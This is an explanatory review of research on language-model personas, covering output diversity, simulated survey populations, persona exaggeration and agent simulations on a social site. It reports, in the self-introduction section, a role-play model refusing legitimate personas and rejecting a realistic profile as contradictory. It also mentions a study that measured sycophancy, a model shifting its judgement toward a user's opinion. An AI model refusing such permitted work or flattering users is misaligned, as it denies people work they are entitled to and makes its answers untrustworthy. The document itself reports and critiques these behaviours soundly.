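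One of these was the persona of a poet known for startling imagery, which widened the spread of the embeddings but did not significantly raise the number of ideas. That count may have missed some of the gain, because it includes only ideas that at least 10 of the 100 sampled responses share. Under the rewordings, the proportion of responses that fitted none of these ideas rose from 20% to about 40%. Those responses could contain new ideas that occurred only once or twice, or metaphors too muddled to classify. Among the responses that did fit, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34% with the poet persona.

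The persona may not have been necessary for this. Another rewording assigned no persona but included an instruction to consider what metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. With that prompt, the most common idea's share fell to 35%, and the effective number of ideas was almost the same as with the poet (3.97 against 3.99).

The poet persona made each model's own responses more varied, but it increased the average distance between the 15 models' typical responses on only one of the 12 topics. A developer who gave the same persona to several models would probably get more varied text from each without making the models more distinct from one another.

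### Coarse and detailed personas

The poet is a single persona that prompts the model to be original. Kambhatla and colleagues tested a more common use, in which a model writes one response as each of many ordinary personas. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly, a dataset of human-written instructions and answers, and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection written by language models. They used a detailed version of each persona and a coarse version that kept only the first clause. In half the conditions, the prompt also limited the response to roughly the length of the human answer.

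The researchers scored each condition by assigning each of the 100 prompts a different persona and measuring how varied the 100 responses were. They repeated this with 100 random assignments and averaged the scores. The table gives the compression ratio, where lower numbers mean more varied wording. The human answers scored 2.51.

| Model | No persona | Coarse persona | Detailed persona | No persona, length limit | Coarse persona, length limit | Detailed persona, length limit |
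|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.74 | 2.61 | 2.62 | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.77 | 2.64 | 2.63 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Personas made every model's wording more varied, but making the personas more detailed added almost no further variety. "A PR manager" worked about as well as a PR manager with a list of specialities. For the three Llama models, the length limit alone increased variety more than any persona did. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit helped slightly more than coarse personas and slightly less than detailed ones, and detailed personas combined with the limit gave the best score.

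Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical diversity especially in larger models, but the table doesn't really support this. Without a length limit, detailed personas improved the ratio by 0.12 for the smallest Llama model and by only 0.06 for the largest.

Their conclusion depends mostly on DeepSeek-V3, the only model in which personas consistently reduced self-repetition, the reuse of long word sequences in different responses. Without a length limit, its self-repetition score fell from 0.86 to 0.59 with detailed personas. The score rose from 1.89 to 2.50 in Llama-3.3-70B, and it also rose in the two smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest of the four, with 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but it also comes from a different developer, so its size may not explain the difference.

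The rise in self-repetition may come partly from responses that sometimes begin by naming the persona. Two of Llama-3.3-70B's six sample responses in character open with "As a PR manager". If responses for many of the hundred personas open this way, they add a repeated phrase to text that is otherwise more varied.

The change a persona makes can be superficial. When Kambhatla and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for the best day trips near San Francisco, it recommended Palm Springs, which is several hundred miles away. It gave the same recommendation as a PR manager and as a PR manager for influencers, adding in the second case that influencers love to take photos there.

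However, the experiment provides little evidence about the diversity of ideas. Each set of 100 responses answers 100 different prompts, so the scores measure how much a model repeats its phrasing across tasks, not whether several personas would answer the same question differently. BERTScore, which compares embeddings and is meant to capture meaning, hardly changed with personas. But it ranged only from 0.53 to 0.58 across all conditions, including the human answers, so it may be insensitive.

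Kambhatla and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt in one case, where DeepSeek-V3 wrote under a length limit. Its responses under the coarse and detailed personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. That score may not mean the responses were closely alike, because Schaeffer and colleagues, using a different embedding model, found scores of about 0.7 for responses to the same prompt with quite different ideas. A comparison with responses that had no persona, or a different one, would show how much the persona matters, but Kambhatla and colleagues report neither.

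They also examined datasets of requests that a model had invented for different personas to make. These requests were less varied than human ones. Their compression ratios were 2.84 for PersonaHub and 3.20 for Tülu 3, another dataset built from its personas, while two sets of human requests scored 2.58 and 2.47. The comparison includes no requests that a model invented without a persona, so personas may still have increased variety, though not to the human level.

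### Ten fans in a concert chat

Personas had a much larger effect in an experiment where the agents without them were nearly identical. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten agents posted live chat messages while a person watched a four-minute performance by the South Korean girl group LOONA. Every eight seconds, Qwen2.5-32B received a description of the action on stage and the latest messages, and determined whether each agent would post.

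Eleven K-pop fans watched the performance under two conditions. In one, each agent had its own persona, with an age, a home city, a chat style and usually a favourite member of the group. In the other, the agents differed only in their first names and random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).

Without personas, all ten agents behaved almost identically. The shared prompt told them to watch silently most of the time, but each posted about 32 messages, the maximum possible. In one session, all ten wrote "orbits assemble" before the show, copying an example from the prompt (Orbits are LOONA's fans). The researchers had even raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 in this condition, because at 0.7 the agents kept copying examples word for word.

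With personas, the typical gap between the most and the least talkative agent grew from one message to 23. The agents also differed much more in message length and in their use of emojis and capital letters. The quietest agent, a "lurker" who only reacts to her favourite member, Gowon, posted 9.2 messages on average.

Some of the instructions had little effect. A first-time viewer whose persona included the sentence "You type rarely" posted 30.8 messages on average. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model follows an identity, such as being a lurker, better than an instruction about behaviour. But the lurker's persona also includes a behavioural instruction to say nothing most of the time. A simpler explanation is that the prompt gave the two quietest agents a clear signal for when to speak, by telling them which members were singing. An instruction to type rarely provides no such signal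 to a model that decides afresh every eight seconds whether to post.

The control condition probably makes personas look more effective than they are. Ten copies of one model, given almost the same prompt and reading each other's messages, are about as likely to repeat one another as any agents could be. Almost any difference between their prompts, perhaps even random text, might have made their messages less alike.

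The viewers noticed much less difference than the measurements suggest. They rated the chat with personas as more natural (5.45 against 4.00 on a seven-point scale), but eight of the eleven said they could not clearly tell individual personas apart. Their ratings of connection to the audience, engagement and emotion hardly differed between the conditions. Even the evidence that the chat seemed more natural is weak, because this was the only significant result among ten measures (p = 0.045). If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

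### Choosing a whole set of personas

All of these experiments used personas that somebody had written or picked one at a time. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, instead chose sets of personas for their variety as a group. They computed an embedding of each persona description and looked for a set S with the largest possible value of

dispersion(S) = the smallest distance between any two personas in S

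This keeps two similar personas from both entering the set. The researchers also tried choosing personas to represent the whole collection, so that most of the others were close to a chosen one. That set was less spread out, because most personas in the collection resemble one another.

In the most successful method, a language model also wrote new personas. It repeatedly rewrote the most unusual ones, using written feedback on how to make them more unusual, and kept those that passed a validity check and were far enough from existing personas. The researchers then applied the dispersion rule to the enlarged collection. The smallest distance between two personas in the resulting set was 24.4, compared with 13.7 in a random set.

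The method does not take the task into account, so the same personas can be used with any prompt. Moon and colleagues tested them with the model Gemma-4-31B on the Alternative Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a tin can. The model produced 25 uses per object in each condition. In the table, spread measures how much of the embedding space the responses occupy, and another language model scored the responses for creativity and usefulness. Figures marked with "about" are calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

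| Prompt | Spread | Categories per valid use | Creativity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 0.288 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.331 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.431 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | about 5.15 | about 0.50 | about 3.19 | about 3.4 |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.580 | 3.39 | 3.38 |

The second column of figures is the best evidence in any of these studies that personas can add new ideas. The figures correspond to about seven categories of use per object without personas, eight with random personas and between ten and eleven with the evolved set. The increase in spread is less convincing because Moon and colleagues used the same embedding model to choose the personas and to score the responses, so unusual words that pass from a persona into its response would count as variety.

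However, a prompt that simply asked for creative uses did better than the evolved personas on every measure except usefulness, so personas may be the better choice when people need to use the answers. The two methods also worked well together. Asking for creativity doesn't always help: on a test of listing ten nouns as unrelated as possible, a different creativity prompt lowered the score from 89.1 to 86.1. Random personas left the score unchanged, and evolved ones raised it.

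Moon and colleagues also used requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection. The average similarity between responses fell from 0.946 without personas to 0.864 with random ones and 0.798 with the evolved set. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different responses, rose from 1.39 to 2.17 and then to 2.81. This is a clear gain, but 2.81 is still small for 50 responses.

The link between varied personas and varied responses is weaker than these results might suggest. Across 14 sets of personas, the correlation between the spread of the set and the spread of the responses was 0.55 for these requests and 0.40 for the Alternative Uses Task. With so few sets, the second figure is compatible with no relationship. The researchers also compared a set chosen for dispersion with one chosen to represent the collection, six times on each test, and the dispersed set gave more varied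 responses all twelve times. Only one model wrote the responses, so other models might gain more or less.

### Variety between personas and within one

The same data allow a rough estimate of where the variety comes from. Moon and colleagues report that, in the evolved set, two responses from different personas are on average 0.126 further apart than two from the same persona. If each of five personas wrote ten of the 50 responses, and all the distances are cosine distances, then the average distance was about 0.10 between responses from the same persona and about 0.22 between responses from different personas. Without personas, the average distance between responses was 0.054.

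On this estimate, a single persona widens a model's range somewhat, but most of the gain comes from using several personas, because each has its own fairly narrow default that differs from the others. Suchecki and Florès found something similar in their survey experiment, where running one profile repeatedly reproduced little of the variation among real people who share that profile.

This would explain why extra detail adds so little to the variety of wording. "A PR manager" moves a model away from its default voice, and a list of specialities moves it only slightly further in much the same direction. Detail may matter more for ideas when it gives a model something new to write about. Kambhatla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to imagine returning from an alien abduction with the ability to solve any problem on Earth. Its response without a persona named disease, hunger and climate change,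 and its response as "an academic" named climate change, poverty and disease. When the persona was an academic who specialises in historical clothing, the response was about ending fast fashion by reviving natural dyes.

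## A simulated population of 1,144 people

Moon and colleagues showed that well-chosen personas can make a model's responses more varied, but varied responses need not resemble those of any real population. Xiao and colleagues tested for that resemblance by having eight models play 1,144 personas and comparing their answers to a personality test with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

Each persona has 26 attributes. They include demographic facts such as age, country and income, and personal details such as hobbies, medical history and criminal record. They also include a low, neutral or high level for each of the Big Five personality traits. The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible combinations, such as an accountant who is neurotic and disagreeable.

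Four of the models are general-purpose and four have extra training for role-play. As each persona, every model filled in the Big Five Inventory (the 44-statement personality questionnaire that Frisch and Giulianelli also used), judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale, and wrote three self-introductions. Only the personality test has human answers for comparison.

### Three measures of a population

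One respondent's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population's answers form a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues measure three properties of this cloud.

Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reach. Around each real person, draw a neighbourhood whose radius is the distance to that person's k-th nearest fellow human. Then

Coverage = human neighbourhoods containing at least one persona / all human neighbourhoods

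The Hopkins statistic measures clumping. Pick some personas at random, and the same number of random points in the region the personas span. Let U be the total distance from the random points to their nearest personas, and W the total distance from the chosen personas to their nearest fellow personas. Then

H = U / (U + W)

H is about 0.5 when points are scattered at random. In a clumped population, every persona has a close neighbour, while most random points fall in empty space, so W is small and H approaches 1. H moves towards 0 when points are spaced as evenly as a lattice.

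Local intrinsic dimension (LID) estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around a given point. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, then

LID = −(k − 1) / [ln(r₁/rₖ) + ln(r₂/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ₋₁/rₖ)]

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an estimated dimension of about 1.2, which is roughly what points along a line produce. Distances of 4, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9 and 5 give about 9. In a space with many dimensions, most of the volume around a point is far from it, so its neighbours are all nearly the same distance away.

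A simulated population can do perfectly on one measure and fail another. Suppose nine people have every combination of the scores 1, 2 and 3 on two traits. With k = 1, each person's neighbourhood has a radius of 1. Three personas that score 1, 2 and 3 on the first trait and always 2 on the second reach all nine neighbourhoods, so Coverage is 1 even though the personas never differ on the second trait. If a hundred near-copies replace each persona, Coverage is still 1 but the Hopkins statistic rises towards 1. If nine personas are instead arranged exactly like the nine people, but with ten points added to every score, their spacing and dimension match the people's but their Coverage is 0.

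### Results of the personality test

The table adds three other measures. "Options used" is the effective number of answer options, which is 1 if every persona gives the same answer to a statement and 5 if the personas use all five options equally often. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the level assigned for a trait and the persona's score on it. The last column is the difference between the average scores of high and low personas, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Only the last four models have role-play training.

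| Population | Coverage | LID | Hopkins | Options used | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
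| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the human population on all the measures at once. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its answers varied in only half as many dimensions as people's.

MiniMax-M2-Her's answers reach only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Without the Coverage column, it would look like the best model, because its answers vary in more dimensions than people's and don't clump at all. It used the five options almost equally often and followed its assigned traits poorly, so many of its answers were probably close to random. Random answers vary widely, but they lack the pattern of human answers, in which someone who claims to be talkative usually denies being quiet.

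The other seven models have dimensions between 4.6 and 7.3. That is close to five, the number of trait levels in each profile, and the test measures those same five traits. The models may have based most of their answers on the trait levels and made little use of the other 21 attributes. The human figure of 14.4 is somewhat too high as a target, though, because careless answers and misread statements also add dimensions.

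Some of the clumping may come from the profiles, which give each trait one of only three levels, whereas real people can fall anywhere between those levels. A model that followed such profiles closely would tend to produce clumps.

When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' Coverage and dimension rose only slowly and stayed far below the human values, and the clumping got worse. Switching off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning left its Coverage at 0.64 and its high–low gap at 12.2, so the reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause.

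The comparison with Americans is imperfect because the personas come from six countries, including India and Nigeria. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since the world's population would be harder to cover than one country's. That is plausible for Coverage, but it's less clear that a mixed population should match Americans on the other measures.

The researchers combined attributes without regard to how often they occur together in real life, so unusual people are far more common among the personas than in any country. They describe this as a deliberate stress test. It shows that the models lose much of the variety they are given, but the results might be better or worse for a set of personas with realistic proportions.

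### Exaggerated personas

Most of the models exaggerated their personas. A model that ignored its personas would score near zero in the last two columns of the table, but every model with fidelity above 0.9 put high and low personas more than 6 standard deviations apart, and Qwen3-32B put them 13.7 apart.

Exaggeration can produce high fidelity because fidelity depends only on rank order. Moving the "high" and "low" personas to opposite ends of the scale is the surest way to keep every "high" persona above every "low" one.

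Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical differences between human groups, which are about 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, and with a rule of thumb by which a difference of 2 is "huge". This is too strict, because nobody selected groups such as men and women for being high or low in the trait. A fairer comparison would sort real people into thirds by their own scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. By that standard, Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B don't exaggerate, but the five models with the highest fidelity still do, by a factor of roughly two to three.

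The gap can be large because the groups are far apart or because the members of each group are very alike. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, so two averages can differ by at most 4 points. Even a 4-point difference equals 13.7 standard deviations only if the standard deviation within a group is below 0.3 points. Qwen3-32B's extraverts must therefore have had very similar extraversion scores.

Suchecki and Florès found the same combination in GPT-5-mini, which exaggerated differences between profiles and left out most of the variation within them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of simulated experiments, reports more generally that effects tend to be larger than in people and responses less varied. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), one model's answers typically had about half the spread of human ones.

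Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose proprietary models, but exaggeration occurs in those models too. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor persona's average risk score was 63.4 and the rich persona's was 17.5. That is a difference of 4.15 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

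### Role-play training

Training a model to play characters might be expected to produce a more lifelike population. Xiao and colleagues also tested the models that two of the role-play models were built from, which allows a direct comparison.

CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B further trained on literary characters. Its Coverage was 0.16, down from 0.47 for the original. It answered "neither agree nor disagree" 84% of the time and never chose either of the mild options. The high–low gap nearly halved, but fidelity also fell, so the personas became less distinct and no more individual.

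HER-32B is Qwen3-32B with two further stages of training, first on example role-play and then with rewards. The researchers trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate the model after the first stage. Coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after the first stage and to 0.38 after the second. The second stage brought some improvement, since HER-32B used nearly as many answer options as people do and its answers clumped less than Qwen3-32B's, but those answers mostly fell where people's answers don't.

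Role-play training narrowed the population in both cases, at least as measured by Coverage. This may be weak evidence about the quality of the role-play, because training on scenes from novels might make a model worse at questionnaires and better at dialogue. All the starting models had already been post-trained, so the comparison also doesn't show how ordinary post-training affects a base model's range.

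### How much a profile should matter

The personas seem to have had too little effect on answers to the moral dilemmas. The assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

The prompt may be partly responsible, because its instruction to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer" could easily be read as an instruction to set the persona aside. Politics also may not matter much to the dilemmas, which were about whether the narrator or the other people involved were in the wrong.

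Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much people's backgrounds affect similar judgements. They analysed ten datasets in which people rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The available facts about the raters, mostly demographic but sometimes including attitudes, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. Similar facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

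Two of the ten sets are fairly close to the moral dilemmas, because in both, people rated whether actions described on Reddit were socially acceptable. Demographics explained 0.5% of the variance in one set and 9.7% in the other. A model whose moral judgements barely depend on politics may therefore be partly right.

But people with similar backgrounds still disagree, and a realistic simulated population should too. On the dilemmas, Qwen3-4B's personas effectively used only 1.2 of the five options. CoSER-Llama-8B's personas effectively used 4.27, the most of any model, although they had used the fewest on the personality test. Without human answers for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether that spread is realistic disagreement or noise.

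Hu and Collier also tested whether models use persona information when it matters. They gave models the profiles of 600 real survey respondents and had them predict answers to 21 questions, each with two amounts of background information. The best large model's predictions captured about 81% of the variance that a simple regression on the human data could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none. The models date from 2023, but the result shows that a persona can have a weak effect on a model's answers because the same traits have a weak effect on people's answers.

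Newer models can make the opposite mistake. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave short demographic profiles to two Claude models and two Llama models and compared their survey answers with people's. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

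These are extreme cases. Across all the combinations of question and attribute that Chen and colleagues could compare in the American survey, the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. But the exaggeration could mislead anyone using the answers. When they used the models to identify which group held an attitude most strongly, the result was wrong in at least half of the cases.

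No model predicted individuals' answers to the American survey more accurately than a lookup table, which returned the most common answer among demographically similar people and was right 58.9% of the time. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were right between 17% and 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer.

Politics dominated in one study and hardly mattered in another. The questions differed, but the length of the profiles may also be important. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one trait at a time and measured how far this shifted a model's preference between two answers. Inside a full profile, a trait had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. Chen and colleagues' American profiles had seven attributes, and Xiao and colleagues' had 26.

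The evidence for this explanation is limited. Zhou and colleagues report the percentages for base models, and the effects inside full profiles were small enough for rounding to matter. But the explanation would also fit the personality test, where the profiles were just as long but the questions were directly about five of the attributes. A model may exaggerate the attributes a question is about and neglect the others.

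### What survives in a self-introduction

The prompt for the self-introductions asked for a detailed account of the persona's background and values, so these texts also show which attributes a model uses. On average across the eight models, 89% of the texts mentioned gender, 86% country, 57% politics, 30% age and 23% social class. No model mentioned class in more than 42% of its texts.

Xiao and colleagues warn that a society of such personas would look diverse in gender and nationality but have almost no visible class differences. However, the figures come from crude keyword matching. A male persona counted as mentioning his gender if the text contained "father" or "his", even if the word referred to somebody else. A text that conveyed class through a job or a neighbourhood might not count as mentioning class. People don't usually mention their social class when they introduce themselves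 either, and the study has no human introductions for comparison.

The introductions were sometimes as uniform in order as in content. Llama-3.1-8B followed an 11-part template, from a greeting through family, work, hardship and hobbies to a closing summary of the persona. Qwen3-30B-A3B reordered or dropped parts to suit the persona. Its introduction as a 63-year-old electrician, for example, weaves politics and disability into a life story that includes a husband's death and an old arrest.

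HER-32B occasionally refused to play a persona. It rejected some personas with an intellectual disability, citing its policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. It also rejected an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness as contradictory. The objection about education is reasonable, but the model's other stated reason was that such a personality might not suit a stable accounting career. The researchers had kept neurotic, disagreeable accountants in the set because such people exist.

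### Unusual combinations of traits

Models rarely refuse a persona outright, but even when they agree to play one, they have trouble with unusual combinations of traits. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending.

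The researchers took 60 stances from Pew Research Center surveys and paired each with two contrasting groups, such as liberals and conservatives. Each stance was typical of one group and unusual for the other, which kept the difficulty of the stance itself from affecting the comparison. Seven models wrote statements as each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance. Its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

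| Topic | Stance only | Stance typical of the group | Stance unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to express the assigned stance when it was unusual for the group than when it was typical. Adding the label of a group that typically holds the stance hardly changed the result compared with giving the stance alone, so the difference comes almost entirely from labels that conflict with the stance. These labels sometimes outweighed an explicit instruction about what the persona believed.

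The effect is modest. Even in the worst case, about three quarters of the statements supported the assigned stance. But many real people fit unusual personas. Among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A simulation that gets these people wrong will make the public look more polarised than it is.

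GPT-3.5 was the most reliable of the seven models. It expressed almost every stance on race and gender, whether typical or not, and its score fell only for politics, from 100% to 83.5%. But its statements for a given persona were also the most alike, with a semantic diversity of 0.186, compared with 0.535 for the most varied model. This resembles the trade-off in the personality test, where the models that followed their assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them most.

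These models are old, and newer ones may handle simple conflicts better, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) write that prompted personas drift over long texts and that fine-tuning often replaces their quirks with generic patterns. They propose a training method intended to preserve those quirks.

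### From one task to another

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that describes itself as cautious also acts cautiously, as it would if a persona worked like a personality. They gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personas that were either agreeable or good at self-control, then had them fill in questionnaires and perform a related task.

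The agreeableness task measured sycophancy. A model judged a moral dilemma, then was given it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether its answer changed. The self-control task was a card game in which turning over more cards brings more reward but also more risk.

The personas strongly changed the questionnaire scores in the intended direction, but they had little effect on behaviour. Han and colleagues wrote each persona in three ways. With all three, risk-taking was not a reliable sign of whether a model had the self-control persona, and the evidence from sycophancy was weak and inconsistent. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that personas make a model's descriptions of itself more consistent without tying them more closely to its behaviour.

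Personality also predicts specific behaviour only weakly in people. Correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, according to *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026). This makes a small effect on the card game less surprising.

The same study also found that personas can change how agents behave, not just how they describe themselves. Agents with different personas chose between locations under threat from a predator, and the researchers estimated each agent's attitude to risk from its choices. Agents whose personas implied more risk-taking generally took more risks. The rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.93 when the persona directly described an attitude to risk ("You are a moderately risk-tolerant person") and 0.88 when it consisted of Big Five statements. A rank correlation shows that the personas came out in roughly the right order but not how much they differed,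 so the effects may have been small.

Zhou and colleagues examined how far such effects carry over to new questions, models and prompts. They measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version with further training. For each pair, they used 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements to estimate how much the further training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. They then tested the estimates on 45 new questions.

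In the OLMo-3 pair, separate estimates for each attribute and type of question predicted the new answers better than assuming that training had changed every effect equally. Estimates borrowed from other pairs did not significantly improve on that assumption. When the prompt was reworded, estimating the effects again worked better than rescaling the old estimates in all six pairs tested, though changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm. It would be wise to recheck a persona after changing either the model or the prompt.

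A strong response to personas also does not guarantee realistic answers. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model on American survey questions, and in six of eight comparisons the version that responded more strongly to personas matched people's answers worse. Most of this disadvantage came from overconfidence, and adjusting each model's temperature to fit human answers almost removed the disadvantage.

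The adjustment cannot correct a model that reverses the difference between two groups, for example one that shows older people as more likely to agree with a statement when younger people are more likely to. In a separate test, the models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers split the human respondents in half, the direction was the same in both halves 95% of the time.

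## Social media agents: what the persona changes and what the model fixes

An agent's posts reflect both its persona and the model that runs it. To separate their effects, researchers have to give the same personas to several models. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this in a simulated social network, then tested how well a simple program could identify the persona and the model from the text alone.

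### Guessing the persona and the model

The personas came from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents. Each prompt contained an agent's display name, its short biography and up to five of its old posts. Each simulation had 20 to 40 agents running on two to four models, and the researchers rotated the models so that each persona ran on different ones in different simulations. The 214 simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments.

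The program first turns each text into a list of scores for its words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters. In its basic form, the score is

score = (1 + ln n) × ln(N / d)

where n is the number of times the item occurs in the text, N is the number of texts and d is the number of texts that contain the item. A word that occurs twice in a post scores 11.7 if only one post in a thousand contains it, but 1.2 if half of all posts do. Rare words therefore count for much more than common ones. The program then learns, from texts with known authors, how strongly each item points to each possible author. To classify a new text, it adds up this evidence and picks the author with the highest total.

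With five models to choose from, the program picked the right one 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had not seen in training. With 43 personas to choose from, it picked the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. The table gives the results by model. For the last column, the researchers trained a separate program on each model's texts.

| Model | Model identified | Model identified, new personas | Persona identified |
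|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 97% | 33.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 94% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 87% | 22.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 88% | 85% | 42.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 85% | 84% | 30.7% |

Gemma's texts were the easiest to trace to their persona and among the easiest to trace to their model. A model can therefore express a persona clearly and still keep habits that identify it.

Comparing 92% with 32.6% makes the persona's mark look weaker than it is, because choosing among 43 options is harder than choosing among five. Identifying human authors also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a test on newspaper-style columns in which profiles of common words identified the author 90% of the time with two candidates but only 45% with forty.

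The texts were also short, and roughly seven in eight were comments, whose subject depends partly on the post they answer. When Roytburg and Ippolito pooled each agent's posts and left out its comments, the persona became much easier to identify. The table compares four ways of representing the pooled text.

| Representation | Model identified | Model identified, new personas | Persona identified |
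|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemma embeddings | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| MPNet embeddings | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| StyleDistance embeddings | 76% | 74% | 22% |

With the two general-purpose embeddings, Gemma and MPNet, the program identified the persona more often than it identified the model, even though there were many more personas than models to choose from. So the study doesn't show that the model always affects the text more than the persona does.

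StyleDistance is an embedding model meant to capture style and ignore topic. It identified the language model nearly as well as the others did, but its accuracy at identifying personas fell to 22%. Roytburg and Ippolito interpret this as a sign that the language model is recognisable by its style and the persona by its topics. That seems mostly right, given the prompts. One persona's old posts, for example, discuss the cost of running programs in Solidity, a language for blockchain software. A classifier could recognise that persona from the word "Solidity" even if the rest of the post was in the model's default voice. But 22% is still well above chance, so either the personas affected style a little or StyleDistance picks up some of the topic.

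Identifying the model has a similar weakness, since a few telltale phrases may be enough. GLM-4 often used "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", and Magistral often used "alright listen". The most distinctive phrases for gpt-oss included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which partly reflect how often it wrote about cryptography. High accuracy shows that such habits persist when the persona changes, but not how much of the text they make up.

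Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged the word scores for each combination of model and persona and looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, the closest match had the same model and a different persona. Chance alone makes a same-model match more likely than a same-persona match, because each combination shares its model with up to 42 others and its persona with at most four. But if similarity didn't depend on the model, only about 20% of the closest matches would have the same model.

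The models' habits affected how other agents responded. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral. In simulations with four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variance in comments per post and the persona 5.6%. Length was part of the reason, since adjusting for it roughly halved gpt-oss's lead in those simulations. Once the researchers accounted for length and wording, knowing the model added almost nothing, so the agents seem to have been responding to the text itself.

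### Thirteen agents on a live site

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on the real Moltbook for a week. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent act on its own over long periods and stores the agent's instructions in text files, including one that describes its personality and another that sets its operating rules.

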